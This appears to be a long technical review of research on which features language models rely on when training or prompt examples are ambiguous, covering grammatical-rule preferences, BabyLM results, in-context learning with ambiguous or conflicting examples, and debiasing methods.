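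Irregular verbs against title case is a typical resistant pair. The models pretrained on 1 million words never adopted the grammatical rule, although they eventually gave up the surface one. Those pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words adopted it reliably only when 100 training sentences, or 1% of the set, were disambiguating. RoBERTa-base needed ten disambiguating sentences.

RoBERTa-base also usually chose grammar over the presence of "the" without any disambiguating examples, even though "the" separated the two classes perfectly and seems trivial to detect. Lovering and colleagues similarly found that their pretrained models sometimes preferred a grammatical rule, but the researchers had measured how easy each feature was to extract.

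### Would extractability explain the gap?

A score on Warstadt and colleagues' control tasks, like a probe's accuracy, does not measure how much training data the model needed. A model pretrained on 100 million words might therefore detect irregular verbs almost perfectly but need far more data to learn to do so than to learn to detect title case. Further pretraining could narrow that difference without changing the control scores, and the model's choice of feature would then shift as relative extractability predicts. "Learning which features matter" could simply be the later part of learning to extract them from little data.

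Models' weak preference for length fits this explanation. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran MSGS on a different set of language models, reports that length was generally the hardest surface feature to detect and morphology the easiest grammatical one. Title case changes most of the words in a sentence, so a model can detect it in many places. But these observations only rank a few features, and the explanation needs a measure that also covers differences between models.

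Prequential description length could serve as the measure of extractability. MSGS includes sentences with every combination of the two features in a pair, so one could measure each feature while holding the other constant, as Lovering and colleagues did. Measuring both features in all twenty pairs would take forty description lengths per model, or 520 for all thirteen models. If extractability explains the preference, the ratio of a pair's two lengths should predict how the switching point varies across pairs within one model and how it moves for a single pair as pretraining increases.

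The decisive test would compare two models with the same extractability ratio for a pair of features but different amounts of pretraining. If both needed the same number of disambiguating examples, ease of extraction would be enough to explain the result. If the model with more pretraining needed fewer, it would also have learned something about which features to use.

The compression account of Marty and colleagues suggests how much the two rules should differ in description length. A learner that keeps the title-case rule must also encode its exceptions, which takes about 114 bits when 0.1% of 10,000 labels are exceptions, 295 bits at 0.3% and 808 bits at 1%. RoBERTa-base stopped using the title-case rule at 0.1%, so for that model the rule about irregular verbs should be at most 114 bits longer than the title-case rule. For the models with 100 million and 1 billion words, the difference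 should be between 295 and 808 bits. Where RoBERTa-base adopts the grammatical rule even without exceptions, that rule should be the shorter of the two. These figures hold only if fine-tuning finds the shortest description, which it may not do, but differences far outside these ranges would count against the account.

### Small models in the BabyLM challenge

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so if language models need billions of words to develop a preference for grammar, they learn very differently from children. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to pretrain models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which drew 162 models from 31 teams. One track limited the training text to 10 million words, and the other two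 limited it to 100 million.

MSGS was one of the hidden tests, which the organisers released only two weeks before the deadline so that teams could not tune their models to them. It counted for 20% of the total score. Another test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), the challenge organisers used only part of MSGS, with six ambiguous tasks and five controls. The ambiguous tasks pair the presence of "the", or its position relative to "a", with three of the grammatical features. They left out title case, the most attractive surface feature, as well as length, first position and irregular verbs.

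The published MSGS score is the mean over all subtasks, which seems to include the controls. If so, a model that scored perfectly on all five controls and followed the surface rule in all six ambiguous tasks would score (5 − 6)/11, or about −0.09. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports a score close to this, −0.097, for BootBERT trained on 10 million words. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports that small models score above 0.9 on the controls, except the one for the syntactic control construction, and lower on the ambiguous tasks.

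If the mean includes the five controls, assuming they all had perfect scores gives the lowest possible average on the ambiguous tasks. The last column of the table shows this estimate. If the controls averaged 0.9 instead, each value would be about 0.08 higher.

| Model | Pretraining text | BLiMP | MSGS | Lowest possible average on ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
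| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.29 | −0.30 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.24 | −0.39 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.13 | −0.60 |

After this correction, most models in the table probably still favoured the surface rule, and only Contextualizer clearly preferred grammar. The uncorrected MSGS column makes every model appear to lean towards grammar.

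The ranking depends little on the correction, and it shows that the amount of pretraining text is not the only thing that matters. Two models pretrained on 100 million words scored well above Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was pretrained on thousands of times as much text. BLiMP scores do not explain the difference, since all three models were within three points of one another on that test. Recognizing acceptable sentences is evidently separate from choosing a grammatical rule in an ambiguous task.

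The two leading models reused their text unusually often. ELC-BERT, which also changed the connections between the network's layers, made more than 450 passes over its 100 million words. Contextualizer recombined chunks of its text forty times, producing as many training samples as 4 billion words would. In the original experiment, models that saw more text may also have benefited from more training. The BabyLM results suggest that repetition can replace some new text, but the teams changed too many things at once to show how much.

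RoBERTa-base's score is lower than the original experiment would suggest, because there it usually followed the grammatical rule rather than the presence of "the". The tasks about relative position may have lowered the average, or the different fine-tuning settings may have affected which rule it followed.

MSGS scores can also be unstable. BootBERT's score fell 37 points on a hundred-point scale when its pretraining text shrank from 100 million to 10 million words, while its BLiMP score fell by only 6. Results can also vary between runs that differ only in their random starting weights, as they did for the classifiers in Warstadt and Bowman's task with "himself" and "themselves". *More Room for Language* fine-tuned each model twenty times on every pair of features, which is a more reliable basis for comparison than a single run.

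Later work has relied more on BLiMP. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare representative studies of grammar learning in small models. Their overview lists MSGS only for the first BabyLM challenge. They also object to counting words without counting passes over the data, because a model that reads 100 million words ten times gets more practice than a child who hears them once. The third and fourth challenges limited training to ten passes, which would have ruled out ELC-BERT's method.

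### Removing the direct evidence

Pretraining text might teach a model to prefer a grammatical rule over a surface rule by including sentences that contradict the surface rule, or by making grammatical structure so useful elsewhere that the model also relies on it when choosing between the two rules. For questions, one contradicting sentence is "Was the string quartet he is rehearsing composed by Mozart?", where the auxiliary that moved to the front was not the first one in the statement. Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, tested whether models can learn the grammatical rule without such sentences.

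Warstadt estimates that about one in a thousand sentences of ordinary written text contradicts the "first auxiliary" rule. To remove them, Warstadt used a parser to find every sentence that seemed to have both a question-like word order and more than one verb that could have moved. In a check against human annotations, the filter caught 99% of the relevant sentences, but about half of what it removed was harmless. It removed 1.7% of the words in the written training text, which Warstadt replaced with other filtered text to keep the datasets the same size. After filtering, about one sentence in 100,000 still contradicted the rule.

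Warstadt then pretrained 48 RoBERTa models, 24 on filtered text and 24 on unfiltered text. Each group had three models for every combination of four dataset sizes, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and two kinds of text, written English and subtitles. Without fine-tuning the models, Warstadt tested whether each one assigned a higher probability to a correct question than to an incorrect one. In four of the eight sentence templates, both rules produced the correct question, and in the other four only the main-clause rule did.

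All models did better than chance on the examples that linguists usually discuss, with or without filtering. But the incorrect versions of these examples contain unusual word pairs, so a model could reject them without any rule for questions. One contains "that playing", a sequence that is rare in English. When Warstadt used templates without such pairs, many models did worse than a simple baseline that only counts short sequences of words. On one template, some models were nearly always wrong, as the "first auxiliary" rule would predict.

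Filtering somewhat reduced accuracy on questions in models trained on written text, but had little effect in those trained on subtitles. BLiMP scores hardly changed in either group, so the filter had not damaged the models' grammar in general. The filter also removed many harmless questions, so the missing counter-examples may not have caused the drop. If they had, accuracy should have fallen mainly on templates where the two rules disagree, and Warstadt saw no clear sign of that.

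The best models give the clearest support for indirect evidence. Warstadt took the model with the highest BLiMP score from each group trained on 1 billion words. These models were nearly always above chance on the templates where only the main-clause rule gives the right answer, and filtering made no consistent difference. A filtered set of this size still contained roughly 1,000 counter-examples, but the rest of the text must also have contributed. An unfiltered set of 10 million words contains about as many counter-examples, and models trained on sets of that size were less accurate.

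Warstadt's explanation comes from Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), who argued that a learner can describe English as a whole more simply by assuming that sentences have a hierarchical structure. Verb agreement, passives and many other patterns depend on that structure. A model that already represents it needs little more to represent the main-clause rule, even if the "first auxiliary" rule looks simpler on its own. Pretraining on other constructions could therefore make a rule that the text seldom demonstrates more extractable, by shortening its description. Warstadt did not measure description lengths, so the experiment is compatible with this explanation but does not test it.

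An earlier, small-scale attempt to supply indirect evidence was less successful. Mulligan and colleagues (2021), whose work Warstadt reviews, trained networks on artificial sentences that gave clear evidence for other structural rules. This sometimes weakened the "first auxiliary" rule but never led the networks to use the main-clause rule consistently. Useful indirect evidence may be spread too widely through natural text for a few constructions to replace it. *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, 2024) extends the filtering approach by removing certain other constructions from training text and, as its title indicates, reaches a similar conclusion.

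### Does child-like text help?

Researchers have also varied the kind of training text while keeping the amount small. Among the studies Bazin and colleagues review, Padovani and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on either transcripts of conversations with children or Wikipedia, and Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia with a mixture that was 75% transcribed speech, using between 10 and 50 million words. Across the studies, Bazin and colleagues find that child-like text has mixed effects on grammatical benchmarks and that the models generally stay below human performance. Presenting text in order of difficulty, as children tend to encounter it, has not brought consistent gains either.

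Most of these benchmarks compare the probabilities of paired sentences, as BLiMP does. Bazin and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' (2026) argument that a sentence's probability depends mainly on its meaning, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. This objection also applies to Warstadt's filtering experiment, but less to MSGS, which tests the labels a model gives after fine-tuning. A model trained on child-like text could therefore score the same as one trained on Wikipedia in these comparisons and still choose a different rule when its fine-tuning data are ambiguous.

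## Feature preferences revealed by ambiguous prompts

Researchers testing for grammatical rules fine-tuned their models on thousands of labelled sentences, and this training could change what a model represents as well as which rule it follows. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the model's answer depends on what it can already do with the examples in the prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes fine-tuning as writing new information into the weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining, and in-context learning as forming a memory that starts afresh with each prompt.

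If the examples in a prompt fit two features equally well, the model's choice between them must come from its earlier training. Such ambiguity is common because prompts tend to be short. GPT-3's length limit left room for only about sixteen examples, too few to rule out most alternatives.

### Sixteen examples for GPT-3

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. The two versions also differ in their pretraining data, so instruction training may not explain every difference between them.

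Each prompt contained sixteen ambiguous examples in random order, eight labelled 0 and eight labelled 1, and no description of the task. For each pair of features, Si and colleagues drew three such sets of examples and averaged the results on 1,200 disambiguating test items. They calibrated the label probabilities to offset language models' tendency to favour certain answers whatever the input, such as the most frequent or most recent label in the prompt.

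Their score, *h*-accuracy, is the share of test items on which the model's answer *f*(*x*) matches a feature *h*(*x*):

$$A_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

Here *n* is the number of test items, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model's answer on item *i* matches the feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose the test has 600 reviews that praise restaurants and 600 that complain about films. A model that labels 570 of the restaurant reviews 1 and 540 of the film reviews 0 agrees with sentiment on 1,110 items, so its accuracy is 0.925 for sentiment and 0.075 for topic.

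The experiment's four tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxicity in online comments, judging entailment between two sentences from MNLI, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each task, the dataset's original label was the target feature. The table gives accuracy on the target feature when it competed with each of the other features, so a value below 50% means the model mostly followed the other feature.

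| Target feature | Competing feature | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| | Film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality mentioned | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| | Race mentioned | 53.0% | 50.9% |
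| | Religion mentioned | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| | Length | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| | Negation | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to the question | Question word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| | Comparison question | 34.0% | 68.0% |
| | Passage length | 37.8% | 74.6% |

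Both models strongly preferred sentiment to every surface feature of the reviews, but the base model split almost evenly between sentiment and topic.

Si and colleagues report no clear preference in the toxicity task, which fairly describes the instruction-tuned model but not the base model. The base model followed capital letters rather than toxicity on about two thirds of the items, and length on almost as many. It had no clear preference only when the alternative to toxicity was the group of people a comment mentioned.

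On the two tasks with pairs of texts, the instruction-tuned model favoured the target feature in all eight comparisons and the base model in only one. Instruction training may have included similar tasks, which could have led the model to treat the examples as an entailment task. The base model may have been unable to judge entailment from sixteen examples. Si and colleagues chose these large models because smaller ones often did no better than chance on such tasks, but they don't describe a control that tests each feature separately, like the one in the study of grammatical preferences. A low score for entailment can therefore reflect a lack of ability as easily as a preference for another feature.

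### Steering the choice

Si and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt, each meant to make the model use one particular feature:

- **Label words.** Meaningful words replace 0 and 1, such as "negative" and "positive" for sentiment or "short" and "long" for length.
- **Instruction.** The prompt begins by describing the task, for instance predicting whether a review ends with an exclamation mark or a full stop.
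- **Explanation.** Each example includes a reason for its label, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark."
- **Disambiguating examples.** Eight of the sixteen examples now fit only the intended feature.

The next table shows average accuracy on the intended feature with the original prompt and the percentage points each change added. The averages for the target feature exclude sentiment analysis, where both models already preferred the target.

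| Prompt | Towards the target: base | Towards the target: instruction-tuned | Towards the competitor: base | Towards the competitor: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

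Instructions had little effect on the base model, as expected without instruction training. Explanations shifted the instruction-tuned model towards the competing feature more than disambiguating examples did, even though the examples given with the explanations still fit both features.

According to Si and colleagues, these changes work best when the model already leans towards the intended feature or has no strong preference, and worst when it strongly prefers the other feature. But the results for individual features suggest that other factors matter too. The table below shows how often the instruction-tuned model followed each of four features that competed with sentiment.

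| Intended feature | Original prompt | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 3.4% | About 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

The model strongly preferred sentiment to topic, but three of the four changes almost completely reversed that preference. No change produced such a reversal for punctuation. Si and colleagues note that it is generally hard to steer models towards features unrelated to meaning, and they suspect that models have more trouble recognising some of these features, such as word overlap. If so, these results partly reflect extractability, because a prompt can direct a model to a feature only if the model can detect it.

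The 2.0% for disambiguating examples is remarkable because sentiment no longer carried information about the label in those prompts. It agreed with the label in eight of the sixteen examples, while punctuation agreed in all sixteen. If a model assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong, each of the eight examples that fit only punctuation multiplies the odds in favour of punctuation by nine, and together they multiply the odds by about 43 million. If it assumes that 40% are wrong, they multiply the odds by only 26. The model therefore had a very strong preference for sentiment, gave the labels very little weight, or could not use the punctuation.

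Si and colleagues cite other research that found models make little use of how inputs and labels correspond in a prompt. On this view, the examples mainly help the model recognise a task it has already learned, and labelling reviews by sentiment is a very familiar one. The same examples had more effect on the base model. With eight disambiguating examples, it followed punctuation on 26.9% of items and length on 64.8%.

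### Why punctuation loses to sentiment

A short program could find the final punctuation mark by checking one character. A program that detects sentiment would need a large vocabulary and a way to handle phrases like "not nearly as good as people say". If networks preferred the feature with the shorter definition, they should have strongly favored punctuation over sentiment.

A feature that is simple to define may still be hard to extract from a pretrained model. Sentiment affects the choice of words throughout a review, so representing it helps a model predict text. Knowing whether a review ended with an exclamation mark or a full stop helps much less in predicting what comes next. After pretraining, sentiment may therefore be easier to decode than final punctuation, despite being far more complicated to define. RoBERTa-base similarly relied on some grammatical rules rather than on the simpler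 cue of whether "the" was present.

The other possible explanation is that pretraining taught the model which features usually determine labels. Web text contains many reviews labelled by sentiment and presumably very few labelled by punctuation, so the model might choose sentiment even if it could extract both features equally well.

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave a language model with 70 billion parameters prompts in which nonsense words labelled coloured shapes, described by a colour word and a shape word. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the model generalised by colour more often than by shape. This preference is hard to attribute to a difference in difficulty, because both features were ordinary words in the prompt and neither should have been much harder to read.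 Chan and colleagues suggest that the way people use colour words in conversation may be responsible, but they did not test this.

Deciding between the two explanations for sentiment would require measuring extractability and preference in the same model. No published study appears to have done this for competing features in a prompt, and Si and colleagues say extractability is not straightforward to extend to in-context learning. One could calculate a description length from the probabilities a model assigns to each new label as the prompt grows. But these probabilities would also depend on the model's prior over tasks, so a short description length for sentiment would fit both explanations.

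A probe trained on the model's internal vectors would avoid that problem, but it might not measure what the model can use when answering a prompt. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) compares probe results with models' direct answers about features of optimisation problems. Sometimes a probe could read a feature that the model could not report, and sometimes the model could report a feature that the probe could not read. The second case can occur when a value is written plainly in the prompt, since the model can report it without forming a representation that is useful to the probe.

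### Following a rule or the nearest example

A model may also answer without adopting either of these two rules, by comparing each new input with the examples and copying the label of the most similar one. Chan and colleagues designed a test for this. Suppose a prompt labels a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "wug", and the model must then label a blue circle. Colour alone explains the labels, so a model that follows the simplest rule answers "wug". A model that goes by overall resemblance has no clear answer, because the blue circle shares its shape with a "dax" and its colour with a "wug".

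Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial versions of this problem. The transformers always followed the rule when they had learned the labels through training, which stored the information in their weights. When the same kind of information appeared only in the context, they split evenly between the two labels. They had earlier been trained to use the context, but on problems that either strategy could solve.

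The 70-billion-parameter language model was partly rule-based. Compared with prompts in which neither feature predicted the label better, it relied more on colour when colour determined the label, and more on shape when shape did. A 7-billion-parameter version did this less, and a 1-billion-parameter version classified almost entirely by resemblance. Making the transformers trained on artificial data larger did not make them more rule-based, but training them on problems that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues therefore suspect that natural language contains enough rule-like structure for models to learn rule-based behaviour from it, but only if the models are larger.

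In ambiguous prompts, a model that goes only by resemblance could score near 50% without weighing one rule against another. A restaurant review full of praise, for example, resembles the positive film reviews in sentiment and the negative restaurant reviews in topic. Resemblance might explain the near-even scores on toxicity, although a mixed rule or a constant answer would give the same result.

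It is also risky to predict a model's behaviour with prompts from its behaviour after fine-tuning, because the same architecture can generalise differently from the same kind of evidence depending on whether that evidence is stored in the weights or in the context.

### Cues planted in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, inserted surface features into their prompts, whereas the reviews in the GPT-3 experiments contained them naturally. In prompts with four examples, they added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to the end of every example with one label. They then added it to test items with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell. They tested two versions of GPT-2 and four of OPT, Meta's series of open language models.

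The planted cues misled every model to some extent. The largest OPT model, with 13 billion parameters, classified 96% of film reviews correctly without the planted sentence and 62% with it. The larger GPT-2's accuracy on another set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22% when the researchers planted a single word.

Tang and colleagues also tested the prompts on ordinary reviews without the cue. Accuracy on these reviews changed by less than seven percentage points, so the models could still assign the cued label when the cue was absent. For the models, the cue seems to have been sufficient but not necessary for the label, as in a classifier that outputs 1 if a review is "positive or about a film".

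Several differences could explain why GPT-3 almost ignored punctuation while cues misled Tang and colleagues' models. Their models were smaller and saw fewer examples, and an identical sentence is much more conspicuous than an exclamation mark. Cues misled the models most at the end of an example, right before the label. Subtler cues, such as rewriting the text in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, also had an effect.

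In prompts with eight examples, the planted sentence reduced accuracy more when it appeared in one example than when it appeared in four. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model weighs evidence for a rule. Tang and colleagues interpret it as a remarkable ability to detect shortcuts, but a model that relies on resemblance to the examples might behave the same way, because a test review ending with the planted sentence would closely match the one example that contains it.

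They also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, which their results only partly support. OPT-13B lost more accuracy than the three smaller OPT models in six of eight comparisons, but the loss did not increase steadily with size among those three. On product reviews with the planted sentence, OPT-13B lost the least, 35 points compared with 49 to 59 for the others. The smaller GPT-2 was already at chance on ordinary reviews, so comparing the two GPT-2 models gives only weak evidence for an effect of size.

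### Ambiguous and conflicting examples in newer models

GPT-3, GPT-2 and OPT are all old models, and nobody seems to have repeated Si and colleagues' full set of comparisons on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies use ambiguous examples too, but they address narrower questions.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares ambiguous and clear examples in a task where the model names a product's producer. The pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could link a missile to its producer or to its country, whereas "Gmail: Google" clearly links a product to its producer. With the ambiguous pairs, the parts of the network that represent the producer task became less active, and the parts that represent the country task also became active.

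Adding more ambiguous examples does not solve the problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight examples of a relation, such as the one between a country and a sport. Models were more accurate with examples that identified the relation than with ambiguous ones, and this advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

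However, a few clear examples can be enough for a model to infer the intended rule. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts where seven of the ten examples were also compatible with copying the input. The model still got 95% of the answers right. The researchers then replaced parts of its internal computation with values from fully ambiguous prompts. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they did this for the three clear examples but hardly changed when they did it for the seven ambiguous ones, so the model was evidently getting the rule from the clear examples.

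Its ambiguous examples left the intended rule open but never contradicted it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested what happens when one example contradicts the rule. In one task, models had to infer an arithmetic operation from worked examples, one of which followed a different operation. In the other, models learned made-up words for real concepts. Without examples, the models could only guess at either task, so they couldn't rely on answers they already knew.

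The four models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 series and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. One corrupted example lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight examples were correct. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually came from the corrupted operation (81% of cases for one Qwen3 model and 71% for one Llama model), so the models were following the minority rule and not just making random errors.

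Eight contradictory examples barely shifted GPT-3 from using sentiment to using punctuation, while here a single one often misled a model. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the view that evidence in a prompt affects a model most when the model has no prior preference. It also shows that a model can give that evidence too much weight as well as too little, since a learner that preferred the rule with the most support would have ignored the one exception.

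This study also comes closest to measuring what a model encodes and what it chooses in the same experiment. Probes trained on the models' internal vectors could detect both the correct and the corrupted operation, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The models' predictions began to favour particular operations only in the late layers. But the study measured how confidently the probes detected each operation, not how much data they needed to learn it, so it cannot show whether the operation a model adopted was the easier one to extract.

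Jiao and colleagues also switched off some of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that responded most to the corruption. This improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it. But the larger Qwen3 model gained less than 2%, so these heads account for only part of the problem.

### Examples against written rules

Instructions shifted the instruction-tuned GPT-3's feature preference even though the examples fit both features. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit conflicts by giving models two descriptions of a function that required different answers to the same question. Each description took one of four forms: plain language, a formula, a sentence containing mathematical notation, or a set of worked examples, usually ten. The researchers generated 550 such conflicts and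 swapped both the order of the descriptions and which function each form described, so neither could explain an overall preference for one form.

Among answers that matched one of the two functions, models followed formulas over examples in 93%, formulas over plain language in 87%, and plain language over examples in 78%. Presentation order usually made little difference. Models varied considerably when examples competed with plain language. GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 56% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B only 3%. Within each of three model families, the more capable versions tended to follow examples more often.

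Examples are at a disadvantage in this comparison because the model has to infer the function from them, while a formula states it. A separate test with Boolean logic removed that disadvantage by pairing a formula with a truth table, which lists the answer for every possible input. The model could look up the answer in the table but had to work it out from the formula. Even so, the models tested followed the formula 88% of the time on average. They therefore favored the source that required more computation, though this result concerns the form of a description rather than a feature of the input.

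The preferred cue varied between models. In 67 programming tasks, the documentation described one behaviour and the tests required another. Gemma-3-4B followed the tests 16.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 followed them 97.1% of the time. Stronger models generally favoured the tests more, though the ranking did not match capability exactly.

In conflicts between rules for prescribing drugs, worked examples were again the least influential form, but the three written forms had no consistent order of influence. The content of the rules also mattered, as all nine models favored the stricter of two rules, choosing it 52% to 87% of the time. This preference did not help them find the genuine rule, because the researchers had made the false rule stricter in about half the cases and more permissive in the rest. Most of the models chose the genuine rule only slightly more often than chance.

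## Decodable features that go unused

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation between extractability and the choice of feature does not establish causation. Pretraining could make grammatical features easy to extract and, separately, teach a model to rely on them. Hermann and colleagues' experiments with amplified features and altered backgrounds do show causation, but they changed the inputs, so they don't show what happens when pretraining makes a feature easier to extract.

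### Changing extractability before fine-tuning

Lovering and colleagues suggest a direct test of whether extractability affects which feature a model adopts. Researchers would train a pretrained model on an intermediate task that changes a feature's extractability, then fine-tune it on data where two features compete. The intermediate task could be parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), which may make syntactic features easier to extract. If extractability has a causal effect, models with this extra training should need fewer counter-examples to adopt a grammatical rule. Training a model to sort whole sentences by grammar could directly create a preference for that rule, but parsing avoids this.

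It is unclear whether anyone has run this exact experiment. Feder and colleagues (2021), whose work Belinkov reviews, ran a similar one in the opposite direction. They trained a language model further to remove one property from its representations, using a second probe to help preserve others, and then estimated the property's effect on tasks for which they fine-tuned the model. This shows whether losing a property matters, but not how a model's choice between two features changes as one gradually becomes easier to extract.

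*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows in a simplified theoretical model that a feature completely absent when fine-tuning begins stays absent, while a network that learned the feature earlier goes on to use it. Complete absence is an extreme case, and most features in the conflict experiments were at least partly present from the start.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, also changed networks' early training. They laid a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then fine-tuned the networks on images where texture was a highly reliable cue. The table shows how often the networks followed texture when it conflicted with the object, averaged over two architectures.

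| Texture matched the object in early training | Before fine-tuning | After 1 pass over the data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 7% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 56% | 98% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Early training without a reliable texture barely delayed the switch to texture. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the benefit was still large after one pass. Park and colleagues varied how reliable texture was but did not measure how easy either cue was to extract. Even the best photograph networks identified only 30.5% of the objects in conflict images before fine-tuning, so objects were probably still much harder to extract than texture. The extractability hypothesis would therefore predict the networks' rapid switch to texture, though the experiment does not test the hypothesis.

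### Debiased models that encode more bias

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that models trained to rely less on a bias encoded it more clearly. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and two similar datasets, using methods that discourage a model from relying on known biases such as word overlap. If a model uses whatever is easy to extract, one might expect the opposite result.

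These methods first train a weak model to capture the bias, then use its predictions to adjust the training of the main model. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

$$(1 - p_b)^\gamma$$

where *p*_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 90% whenever all the words overlap, and each of the two other labels 5%. With γ = 2, an overlapping pair labelled "entailment" has a weight of 0.01 and any other overlapping pair a weight of 0.90. MNLI has 2,158 overlapping pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. With these weights, the 261 would have about eleven times the total weight of the 2,158.

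Mendelson and Belinkov then froze each fine-tuned model and trained a linear probe to tell whether a sentence pair has full word overlap. They measured extractability by compression, which is higher when the probe needs fewer bits. The next table compares some of the models trained on MNLI. Its last column gives accuracy on HANS items where the words overlap but the answer is not "entailment", with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

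| BERT model | Compression of word overlap | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | Not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts, small network as weak model | 3.6 | 63.5% ± 5.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% ± 14.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, small network as weak model | 4.8 | 75.3% ± 4.8 |

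All eight debiased models trained on MNLI relied less on overlap than the ordinary model, yet overlap was easier to extract from each of them. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also made overlap easier to extract. On SNLI, another entailment dataset, two debiasing methods were exceptions because they improved accuracy but lowered compression.

Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated each method's gain in accuracy with its gain in compression. Six of their seven correlations are positive, but each covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant alone at the 5% level. The evidence is stronger for a general rise in compression than for the claim that the most successful methods expose the most bias.

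### Before and after fine-tuning

This result seems to conflict with Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, but the two studies measured extractability at different times. Lovering and colleagues measured it from the pretrained weights, to predict which feature fine-tuning would select. Mendelson and Belinkov measured it after fine-tuning, when the model had already selected a feature.

The models that Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned on MNLI all started from the same pretrained weights, so word overlap was equally extractable from all of them before fine-tuning. The models differed in how much the counter-examples counted in training. Lovering and colleagues would predict that a model relies less on overlap when counter-examples count for more, and these models did. The difference in timing therefore removes the conflict with their prediction.

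But a measurement on a finished model cannot simply replace one on the pretrained model. Mendelson and Belinkov also did not measure the features that a model needs to get HANS right, so the target may have become even more extractable than the bias. They did probe the models for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, and debiasing changed the results very little on average.

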